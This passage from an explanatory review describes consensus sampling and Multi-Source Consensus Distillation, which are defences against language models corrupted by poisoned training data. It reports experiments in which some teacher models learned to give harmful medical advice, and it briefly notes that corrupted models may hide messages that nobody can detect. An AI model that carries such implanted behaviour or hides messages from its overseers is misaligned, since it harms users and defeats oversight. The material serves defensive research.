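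Neither count measures harm. Consensus sampling is designed to accept a corrupted model's output when the safe models would have produced it about as often, and its source doesn't make that output more dangerous. A better test would fix a set of unsafe outputs and measure how often each method returns one, as Kalai and colleagues did with the hidden messages.

The paper also describes a feedback step. When someone later finds that a delivered response was unsafe, the system handles similar prompts without the model that gave that response the highest probability. In simulations, about 90 percent of the models the step singled out were corrupted. But the step depends on someone discovering the harm, so it can't help with messages nobody can detect.

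### Consensus sampling with fine-tuned models

*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) tested consensus sampling on models that had learned unwanted behavior from their training data. The paper develops a different method, Multi-Source Consensus Distillation, for developers who buy training data from several suppliers and don't know which to trust. The developer trains a separate "teacher" model on each supplier's data, combines the teachers' predictions to generate new training examples, and trains a new "student" model on these. The student should learn what the teachers have in common, but not the quirks of any one supplier's data.

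One experiment used four teacher models. All four learned to identify a user's intent from a short command, and one to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The researchers ran consensus sampling on them with R = 20 and usually s = 1.

| Teachers giving bad advice | Assumed safe, s | Commands answered, of 360 | Answered correctly | Medical questions answered, of 80 | Harmful advice |
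|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 | 326 | 289 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 | 321 | 281 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 325 | 287 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 3 | 360 | 314 | 78 | 1 |

With s = 1, the algorithm answered about 90 percent of the commands, which need only a short answer in a fixed format, but almost none of the medical questions, which need free text. Raising s to 3 solved this problem when only one teacher was bad. However, the three good teachers had trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, so they probably overlapped far more than independent models would.

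The theorem does little to explain that last result. On their own, the three good teachers gave harmful advice 4.2 percent of the time on average, so at R = 20 the theorem guaranteed only that the combined rate would be at most 83 percent, far above the measured rate of 1 in 80.

In another test, two teachers had each learned to begin responses with a different word. Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests because almost every response began with a word the other teacher hardly ever used. With five teachers trained on bad medical advice and one on good advice, consensus sampling answered 89 of 320 medical questions, and two of the answers were harmful.

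Narang and colleagues therefore combine the teachers' probabilities one token at a time, so the system can drop a single disputed word without losing the whole response. Their simplest rule uses the smallest probability that any teacher gives each token. A quorum rule uses the third-largest of the four probabilities. A base-relative rule starts from the original model and changes a token's probability only if all the teachers moved it in the same direction. With two teachers, the result equals the median of the original model's probability and the two teachers' probabilities.

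The table shows how many of 80 medical answers were harmful under each rule, along with the result of training one model on all the data.

| Method | One bad teacher | Two bad teachers | Three bad teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum of three | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| Minimum | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Base-relative minimum | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| One model trained on all the data | 17 | 19 | 34 |

The quorum rule fails once three teachers are bad, because they meet the quorum by themselves. The rate of harmful answers then comes close to their own rates of 49 to 58 percent. The base-relative rule still works because it falls back on the original model whenever the teachers disagree, and the original model gave harmful advice only once in 80 answers. It would offer much less protection if the original model were corrupted.

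The students behaved much like the combined teachers in this experiment. Those trained with the base-relative rule gave two to four harmful answers out of 80 and identified 86 to 88 percent of the commands correctly. A student also answers each request by itself, while consensus sampling has to run all the models on every proposal.

Combining models token by token weakens the mathematical guarantee. At every token, the rule takes the minimum and then rescales the probabilities, which can raise the probability of an unsafe text. If the teachers' overlap is 90 percent at each token, the combined risk over 100 tokens could in theory be about 38,000 times that of a safe teacher. The good results for the token rules are therefore evidence about the behaviors that Narang and colleagues tested, and they don't limit what a corrupted teacher could do.
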